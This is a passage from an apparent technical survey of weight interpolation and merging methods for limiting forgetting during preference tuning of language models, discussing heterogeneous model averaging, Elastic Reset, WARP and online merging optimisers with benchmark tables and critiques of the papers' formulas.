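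Interpolation moves every weight by the same fraction of its total change, so it can't give extra protection to the weights that most affect held-out performance. This straight path gives the best trade-off only if the ratio of held-out sensitivity to reward sensitivity is the same for every weight (or, more generally, in every direction). Otherwise the best path curves, and each part of the network needs its own α.

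Interpolated weights can also perform worse than both the reference and the tuned weights. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. It returns the input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but with their average, (0, 0), it returns zero for every input. Separately trained networks can differ in this way even when they behave identically. A reference model and the model tuned from it rarely do, because the tuning changes the weights only slightly, but the risk grows with heavier tuning. Plotting scores at several values of α will reveal the problem as a dip below the scores at both ends.

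### The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues plotted interpolated models against models from seven other methods. Five were the limits on distance discussed earlier: early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties, LoRA and distillation. The sixth was a moving average of the weights during training. The seventh was grafting, a method from earlier work that copies only some of the tuned weights into the reference model. Grafting appears in the plots but not in the text's list of methods.

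Interpolation had a better Pareto front than nearly all of these methods, on reading comprehension, commonsense questions and translation. The paper gives no table of these scores and doesn't name the exceptions, but the axes of its plots show how much was at stake:

| Test | Range on the axis |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 11 to 18 |
| Commonsense questions (accuracy, per cent) | 53.8 to 55.2 |
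| French–English translation (BLEU) | 5 to 30 |

Translation is the strongest test because the methods had about 25 BLEU points to gain or lose. On commonsense questions, the plot covers only about 1.5 points, so the order of the methods there means very little. The reading scores are low. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, given a few solved examples, scored well above this range on both SQuADv2 and DROP. A model first trained on ChatGPT conversations may well write long answers, which lower F1, so interpolation may have recovered some brevity as well as some reading skill.

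Every interpolated model comes from the same tuning run, so a lucky or unlucky run would shift the whole curve, and the team describes no repeat runs for this comparison. However, the interpolated models do not benefit from picking the best of many runs.

Interpolation also gave a much better trade-off than PPO with KL coefficients (β) from 0.05 to 0.2, though the published plot covers only reading comprehension. The tuned model used for interpolation was presumably trained with β = 0.05, the smallest value at which PPO was stable, so the result favours a weak penalty followed by interpolation over a strong penalty alone. This is expected if the penalty falls short because it doesn't cover some prompts.

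Replay did better than interpolation only on reading comprehension, as noted earlier.

Interpolation's lead over the L2 penalty is harder to explain. If the held-out loss were the squared distance from the reference weights, a model trained to the optimum with an L2 penalty would have the best possible trade-off, and interpolation could at most equal it. Interpolation might do better because real held-out losses are more complicated and real training never quite reaches the optimum. The tuned weights may also contain changes that help neither reward nor the held-out tests, such as random drift from noisy batches. Interpolation shrinks that drift without lowering reward, but so does a penalty, and this comparison isn't enough to distinguish the explanations.

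### The feature-diversity argument

Lin and colleagues offer their own theory, which extends an account of model averaging for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Yong Lin, the paper's first author, published that account in 2023 with a partly different team.

In the simplified classifier, each input carries many features, such as the animal's shape and furry texture in a picture of a dog. Each feature is weak, and with probability p it points to a random class instead of the right one. A model selects n features, adds up their evidence and picks the class with the most support. Using more features makes a wrong answer less likely, because they seldom all fail together. A second model also selects n features, n_o of which it shares with the first.

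The theory compares two cases. If the models' tasks have the same classes, averaging combines their evidence. If the tasks have no classes in common, the second model's features say nothing about the first task, and averaging neither helps nor hurts. The main result, Proposition 5.1, is that the benefit in the first case exceeds the benefit in the second by

F( (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o) ) − F( (1 − p) · √n )

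where F is a function that turns the strength of the evidence into accuracy and rises with it. The difference is largest when the two models share no features and zero when they share them all.

The formula seems to describe a different operation from the one in the paper's definitions, though. It is the correct result for averaging the two models' outputs. The definitions average the weights, both those that select features and those that classify. A feature that only one model uses is then halved twice, so it counts for a quarter, while a feature that both use keeps its full weight. The strength of the evidence is (1 − p) times the sum of these feature weights, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. With 20 features per model, leaving out the common factor (1 − p), this gives:

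| Shared features | One model | Averaged outputs | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 5.16 | 4.47 |
| 15 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.43 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The corrected theory predicts that averaging the weights helps only if the models share fewer than half of their features, and does slight harm if they share more than half but not all. A tuned model is made by small changes to its reference model, so the two probably share most of their features, in which case averaging would not help.

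Another difference is that the classifier has one layer and independent features, while OpenLLaMA-3B is a transformer with 26 layers that generates text. Translation and helpful conversation are neither the same task nor completely separate ones. The theory also covers only an equal average of the two sets of weights, so it can't be used to find the best α. The curves in the one-weight example explain the overall result more simply, without claims about features.

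The team could test this argument. Early layers tend to represent basic properties of the text that most tasks use, such as word meanings, so if averaging helps more when tasks have more in common, it should help most there.

### Averaging one part of the network

To test this, Lin and colleagues split the 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They interpolated one part at a time and kept the other two at their tuned weights.

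Averaging only the input part raised both the reward and the task scores. The paper calls this improvement "magical" and reports it again in models tuned with DPO and PPO. Averaging each of the three parts separately gave clearly different trade-offs. The pattern looked similar in Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B and tuned with DPO, when a separate preference model, PairRM, judged the answers.

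A rise in reward is unexpected, because moving weights back towards the reference model should normally reduce it. Tuning must therefore have pushed the early layers past the point that was best even for reward, or in a direction that had little to do with reward. Feature diversity, random drift and overfitting to the training prompts are all possible explanations. An experiment could distinguish drift from diversity by tuning the same model with several seeds and averaging the input layers of the tuned models, leaving out the reference model. If the rise came from cancelling drift, this average should also increase reward.

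Either way, the finding is more useful than the theory behind it, because it suggests that a developer can restore part of the network to its earlier state without losing anything, and that using a single α for every layer is wasteful.

### Heterogeneous Model Averaging

Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) gives each part of the network its own ratio. An early version of the paper called it Adaptive Model Averaging. Lin and colleagues first tried a few unequal combinations by hand, such as lowering the ratio of the output part by 0.1, and found some that beat the single-ratio curve on several benchmarks. The full method finds the ratios automatically:

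1. Run ordinary preference tuning to get the tuned model.
2. Let the tuned model answer prompts from the tuning data. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest reward and sample about 2,000 of them.
3. Split the transformer into K parts, three by default, each with its own ratio α_k.
4. Fix the mean of the ratios at a chosen α.
5. Adjust the ratios, leaving the weights themselves alone, so that the merged model gives the 2,000 answers the highest possible probability.
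6. Build the merged model with these ratios, using the overall α for the final layer that produces the output.

With a mean of 0.5, for example, the method might choose 0.3 for the input part, 0.5 for the middle and 0.7 for the output. The fifth step replaces a second round of reinforcement learning. Answers from the tuned model already have a high reward, so a merged model that is likely to produce them should have a high reward too. Without a fixed mean, the simplest solution would be to return to the tuned model.

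The formula meant to fix the mean ratio at α instead makes the three ratios add up to α, so their mean is α/3. Multiplying by K, the number of parts, would correct this. If the team's code has the same small mistake, HMA and plain interpolation at the same α are different distances from the reference model. Comparing whole trade-off curves would still be fair, because the curves match models by score rather than by α.

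HMA consistently gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than plain interpolation for best-of-n fine-tuning, DPO and PPO. Splitting the model into six or nine parts instead of three made the trade-off slightly worse, though still better than with a single ratio. As the number of parts grew, reward rose and reading comprehension fell, which the team reasonably attributes to overfitting.

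AdaMerging, an existing method, fits a ratio for each of the 26 layers on labelled data from a task. When fitted on reading comprehension, it did poorly on commonsense questions. HMA uses no benchmark data, so it can't favour one benchmark over another in this way.

That independence has a drawback, because HMA maximizes reward and relies on the mean ratio to limit forgetting. In the two-weight example, reward depends equally on both weights. HMA would therefore choose equal ratios and miss the better model at (0.9, 0.3), because it does not measure how much more the second weight matters to the held-out task. It helps only where reward is more sensitive to some layers than to others. If the layers that matter most to reward also matter most to translation, HMA will move the wrong layers.

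### Zephyr

The largest models in the study were two chat models with about seven billion parameters, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, which was built on Google's Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues applied HMA at α = 0.2 and measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, with GPT-4 doing the evaluation:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
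|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Commonsense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, which would be unlikely if HMA had no effect, but the individual gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so the larger gain in win rate is about ten more wins and the smaller about two, and chance can easily produce differences of that size. The safest conclusion is that HMA recovered a little reading and translation ability without making the answers noticeably worse.

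The table omits the SFT models, so it can't show how much ability Zephyr had lost or how much of it was recovered. It also omits plain interpolation, because the budget for GPT-4's judgments was limited. With PairRM as the judge, HMA did better than plain interpolation on Zephyr-7B-β.

### Which model does α = 0.2 favour?

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 for both plain interpolation and HMA because it reduced the alignment tax in their tests without hurting alignment performance. By their printed formula, α is the tuned model's share, so the recommended model would be 80% reference and only 20% tuned. It is surprising that such a model could keep all of the reward.

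Their plots suggest that α is really the share of the reference model. The main comparison covers rewards from about 5 to 7, presumably with the reference model near the bottom and the fully tuned model near the top. If reward follows the curve in the one-weight example, the two readings predict quite different rewards:

| Reported α | Reward if α is the tuned share | Reward if α is the reference share |
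|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

A plot of models with exactly these three settings has a reward axis from 6.6 to 7.0, which fits only the last column. Another plot, with α from 0.1 to 0.6, has a reward axis from 6.0 to 7.0. If α were the tuned share, the model at 0.1 would have a reward of about 5.4, below the axis range. The Zephyr results also suggest that α is not the tuned share, since a model that was 80% SFT would be unlikely to win more comparisons than the tuned model.

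The estimate assumes a particular curve, so it is good evidence but not proof. Someone could settle the matter with the team's public code. Until then, a developer who wants to follow the recommendation should start with 80% tuned weights and 20% reference weights. In the one-weight example, that mix keeps 96% of the reward gain and removes about a third of the damage, which matches the claim well. Plotting the whole curve is better still, and it takes little compute.

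### Two verdicts on DPO

The paper also contradicts itself on whether DPO causes more or less forgetting than other methods. In a review of related work, Lin and colleagues cite a study of vision-language models that found DPO causes less alignment tax, and say this agrees with their own results. But in an appendix, they report that best-of-n fine-tuning had a consistently better trade-off than DPO.

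DPO could show smaller losses than best-of-n fine-tuning at the end of training and still have lower held-out scores at the same reward. In the plots for HMA, the averaged DPO models cover rewards from about 5.6 to 6.4, and the averaged best-of-n models from about 6.0 to 7.0. A model that gains less reward usually loses less ability. The comparison at equal reward is more informative, even though it is unfair to DPO, as noted earlier.

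### Evidence from other teams

Two other studies from 2024 support averaging, though neither repeats the full comparison. *Disperse-Then-Merge* covers SFT, where scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks also tend to fall late in training. Its method splits the example answers into portions, trains a separate model on each and merges the models. The merged model scored higher on a series of benchmarks than models trained with data curation or regularisation methods.

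The study's hypothesis is that biases in the data cause part of the decline, and that merging would dilute the biases specific to each portion. Suppose the change in each model's weights has two orthogonal parts, one common to all the models and one specific to its own data, each with squared length 1. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging four models keeps the common part whole and cuts the squared length of the rest to a quarter, so the total falls from 2 to 1.25. With the same curvature in every direction, the damage from the curvature term falls by 37.5%. If the common part carries what the developer wanted to teach, the model loses none of it. Interpolating with the reference model shrinks both parts.

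*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) is closer to Lin and colleagues' method. It merged an RLHF-tuned model with the SFT model it came from, which was effective at reducing the alignment tax but gave only modest gains in performance. It attributes this to merging only once, after training, which can only trade between two models whose abilities are already fixed.

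Averaging layers 1 to 8 is a partial exception, since it raised both reward and task scores. The argument still holds for whole models in the one-weight example, where every interpolated model has lower reward but recovers some of the held-out loss. The study therefore merges at each step of training, while the model is still improving.

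## Averaging weights during training

Interpolation mixes two finished models, but developers can also average weights during training. They can keep the average as a separate copy that doesn't affect training, or feed it back into training, where it changes what the model learns next.

### The exponential moving average

The simplest version is an exponential moving average (EMA), a second copy of the weights that trails behind the model. After each update to the model's weights θ, the developer also updates the copy θ̄:

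θ̄ ← d · θ̄ + (1 − d) · θ

The decay d sets how slowly the copy changes. Ouyang and colleagues used d = 0.992 for InstructGPT, so each update replaced 0.8% of the copy with the newest weights. The weights from k updates ago make up 0.008 × 0.992ᵏ of the copy, which halves about every 86 updates. Researchers often summarise the memory of an average as 1/(1 − d), which here is 125 updates, but weights older than that still make up 37% of the copy.

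A run of 256,000 episodes in minibatches of 64 has 4,000 updates, so if the team updated the averaged copy after every minibatch, the copy covered roughly the last 3% of training. If the weights moved steadily in one direction, using the copy would be like stopping 124 updates early. The starting model would make up about one part in 100 trillion of the average, so averaging could restore very little of what GPT-3 could do. The plain PPO model, whose weights the team presumably averaged in the same way, still lost a third of GPT-3's few-shot translation score.

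A short average cancels noise. If a weight varied randomly around a fixed value, independently at each update, the averaged copy would fluctuate only about a sixteenth as much. A much longer average acts more like interpolation with the starting model, which would still make up 14% of the copy after 4,000 updates with d at 0.9995. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B, which included a moving average, interpolation after training beat nearly all the other methods.

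*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) replaced the model's weights at fixed intervals with a weighted average of their current values and their values one interval earlier, then continued training from that average. The training taught English-centred models new languages rather than tuning them on preferences. The method roughly matched continued pretraining that mixed in English text, without using any, but results varied a lot. Compared with ordinary continued pretraining, Llama 2 7B scored ten points higher in Arabic, while Llama 2 13B scored five points lower in Basque. Averaging more often reduced forgetting but could also hinder learning of the new language, and the best interval depended on the language.

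### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, applied the same idea to reinforcement learning:

1. Train as usual and keep a moving average θ̄, which begins as a copy of the starting model.
2. Every n updates, replace the model's weights with θ̄.
3. At the same time, set θ̄ back to the starting model.

The team expected a reset to the starting model to hurt performance too much, so they reset to the average instead. They added the third step because the average itself slowly drifts. They never reset the value function, the network that predicts expected reward, and this helps the model recover quickly.

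Their first test is small but measures forgetting directly. One model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. The researchers pretrained both on ordinary translations, then tuned them together on pairs of French and German sentences, with no English to check against. The English in the middle can then degrade as long as the second model still gets the German right. BLEU from French to German measures the task, and BLEU from French to English measures what the first model has forgotten. These are the final scores, averaged over five seeds:

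| Method | French–German (task) | French–English (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| First model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With the original translation training mixed in | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept almost all of the task gain with no loss in English. It did better on both measures than mixing in translation training, which is a form of replay.

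The comparison with the KL penalty is weaker than it looks, because the penalty measured distance from a small language model trained on English text instead of the usual reference, the starting translator. It therefore discouraged bad English but would barely penalize a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

The second test used the usual penalty. The team tuned GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to finish film reviews as positively as possible, with a sentiment classifier supplying a reward from 0 to 1. They measured forgetting by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next word. The starting model scored 0.489 on sentiment with a perplexity of 32.45. PPO with a KL penalty reached 0.596 and 33.45, and Elastic Reset reached 0.611 and 33.32. The reported error margins on sentiment are ±0.02 for both methods, and those on perplexity are ±0.40 for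 PPO and ±0.23 for Elastic Reset, so neither advantage is clear. Perplexity on film reviews is also a poor measure of unrelated abilities, since the model was learning to write film reviews. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset also beat the baseline with LLaMA-7B, tuned to answer technical questions.

It isn't clear why the resets work. In the translation test, d was 0.99 and the resets came every 23,000 updates. By then the average covers only about the last hundred updates, and the starting model's share of it is effectively zero. Resetting to the average should barely move the model, yet the French–English score jumped back at the first reset, while the task score dipped slightly and recovered within 5,000 updates. One possible explanation is that much of the loss in English quality was noise from recent updates, which the average cancels, since the gradients in this kind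 of reinforcement learning are very noisy. If so, the third step matters little, and a plain moving average might recover much of the loss without any reset.

### A reference that moves

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed SFT model as the reference for the KL penalty with a moving average of the weights of the model being trained.

The two-answer example from the discussion of the KL penalty shows the effect. Suppose the model reaches its optimum under the penalty, and the developer then makes that model the new reference and trains again. Each round multiplies the answers' probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, so after k rounds

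π_k ∝ π_ref · exp( k · r/β )

This is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/k. With β = 1, the better answer has a probability of 0.73 after one round, 0.88 after two and 0.99 after five. A moving reference makes the same change gradually. It limits how fast the model can move but not how far. In WARP's standard settings, the reference had a memory of about 100 steps in a run of 9,000.

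Ramé and colleagues tuned Gemma 7B on conversation prompts and plotted reward against the KL distance from the SFT model. With no penalty, the KL distance reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run there. The fixed SFT reference limited reward to about −0.62 with a β of 0.1 and about −0.46 with a β of 0.01. (The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.) The moving reference with a β of 0.1 reached a higher reward than either.

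The moving reference gave a better front overall, but at low KL distances the fixed reference with a β of 0.01 matched it. The moving reference therefore helped mainly by letting the model reach rewards it could not reach with the fixed penalty, at higher KL distances, where forgetting is also a bigger risk. It offers little to a developer who wants a lightly tuned model.

### Merging separate runs

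WARP's second stage trains several models from the same starting point, each with its own moving reference, and then merges the models. The runs differed only in the order of the prompts, yet their weight changes were almost at right angles to each other.

Ordinary averaging shortens the weight changes from separate runs when they point in different directions. If one run moves two weights by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), the average change is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 1. The merged model is therefore closer to the starting model than either run, with a lower KL distance but less reward than it could have. Ramé and colleagues used spherical interpolation, which keeps the original length and gives (0.71, 0.71). Their merged model had a higher reward than either run, at a slightly higher KL distance than with ordinary averaging.

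Reward rose unexpectedly when Lin and colleagues averaged the early layers with the reference model. One explanation is that averaging cancels random drift. WARP's results fit this explanation, since merging its runs raised the reward without using the reference weights. They don't confirm it, because merging may also have combined different useful things that the runs had learned.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. It found that models trained on new kinds of task drifted away from ordinary language, and that different seeds drifted in different ways, which made the models less intelligible to one another. Averaging might cancel some of that drift. The paper also claims to prove that limiting drift in this kind of training also limits the expected reward, which would mean that averaging can improve the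 trade-off but can't eliminate it.

The third stage interpolates from the merged model back towards the starting model. Ramé and colleagues tried six values of α, the merged model's share, and found that lowering it reduced the KL distance proportionally more than the reward, as in the one-weight example. The interpolated models had a better reward-KL front than the training runs, and the front improved as they merged more runs, up to five. Longer training followed by a smaller α also did better than shorter training, even at low KL distances.

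They then started a new round from the model at α = 0.3 and repeated the procedure up to five times. Each round improved the front by less than the one before. In side-by-side comparisons, a win counts 0.5 if the answer was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better. Against Mixtral 8x7B, a single run with the moving reference averaged 0.07, while WARP averaged 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. The model from the third round took a total of 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for the single run, so some of its lead may come from extra training.

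### KL distance and benchmark scores

Ramé and colleagues treat KL distance from the SFT model as a sign of forgetting. As with the InstructGPT sweep, a small distance on the tuning prompts doesn't show that the model kept its other abilities, so a better trade-off between reward and KL is only indirect evidence of less forgetting.

The WARP paper reports zero-shot benchmark scores for the model from the third round. It beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six tests, including by 1.2 points on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 11.2 on GSM8K. But Gemma 1.1 is not the SFT model that WARP started from, so the comparison can't show how much the model lost or gained during preference tuning. The six tests also don't cover translation or reading comprehension, where InstructGPT's losses were largest.

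### Online merging optimisers

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, by Keming Lu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, merges at every training step. The method first computes τ, the change that SFT made to the base model's weights. At each step, the optimiser proposes an update Δθ to raise the reward, and the method applies

θ ← θ + (1 − w) · F(Δθ) + w · F(τ)

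Here w is the merging weight. In the main version, OnDARE, F keeps each number with a fixed probability and sets the rest to zero. A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest numbers and resolves conflicts where Δθ and τ have opposite signs.

Despite the name, the added term keeps pushing weights in the direction SFT moved them, rather than back to their SFT values. If SFT raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the term keeps pushing it above 0.34. Lu and colleagues first tried merging the model's whole accumulated change with τ, which would have pulled the model back toward the SFT weights, but found that training was unstable.

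The push is also tiny. The best reported w is 0.0000005. Over 5,000 steps, for example, that adds up to 0.25% of the change that SFT made, and less once F has dropped some of it. A push this small seems unlikely to protect much. Random dropping of updates may matter more, and it is all the method does when w is zero. ChildTuning, an existing method that also drops updates, gained 1.04 points on AlpacaEval with Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.57 for OnDARE.

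Training stayed stable on a 1.8-billion-parameter model even when F discarded 99.95% of each update. Merging only every 5 to 200 steps lowered scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, towards those of ordinary training, but lowered the benchmark average less. Merging at every step therefore did more for preference scores than for retention.

### Merging during training or afterwards

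Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with interpolation after training. They tuned three models with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the average over 12 benchmarks and then the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, both in per cent:

| Method | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 41.8 / 3.99 | 57.3 / 10.71 | 57.7 / 22.92 |
| Plain DPO | 41.8 / 4.79 | 58.4 / 11.66 | 58.0 / 24.10 |
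| DPO with a different β | 42.2 / 4.81 | 58.5 / 11.74 | 59.0 / 23.08 |
| Moving average | 41.8 / 4.69 | 58.2 / 12.90 | 58.3 / 24.44 |
| Linear merge after training | 42.0 / 3.83 | 58.2 / 10.01 | 56.8 / 24.12 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 / 4.84 | 59.5 / 11.94 | 59.3 / 25.67 |

OnDARE has the best benchmark average for all three models and the best win rate for two of them. But plain DPO didn't lower any model's benchmark average, so there was hardly any alignment tax to remove. Some scores in individual categories did fall. For example, Qwen 7B's score for staying in one language fell from 75.0 to 71.7 with plain DPO, but was 75.8 with OnDARE.

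The benchmark gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points are also small and depend on the settings. In a sweep over w on the 1.8B model, OnDARE's best average was 41.8, the same as plain DPO's. With IPO in place of DPO, both online methods lowered the average, from 58.1 to 57.0 and 57.3. The clearest benefit came with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), where plain DPO lowered Qwen 7B's MT-Bench score from about 6.9 to 6.25, while OnTIES kept it above the starting score.

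Merging after training did badly here. Both Qwen models lost their entire gain in win rate, and Llama's benchmark average fell below those of the two models that went into the merge. These results are much worse than Lin and colleagues' curves would suggest. However, the table has only one merged model for each starting model, and a different merging ratio α may have worked better.

Evidence for the other methods is weaker. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't include interpolation among their baselines for translation and film reviews. WARP ends with interpolation, so its fronts show the value of the whole sequence. A fair test would compare it with a single long run interpolated in the same way. WARP and the online optimisers come from companies that release their own models, but these experiments don't establish that either company merged checkpoints in those models.
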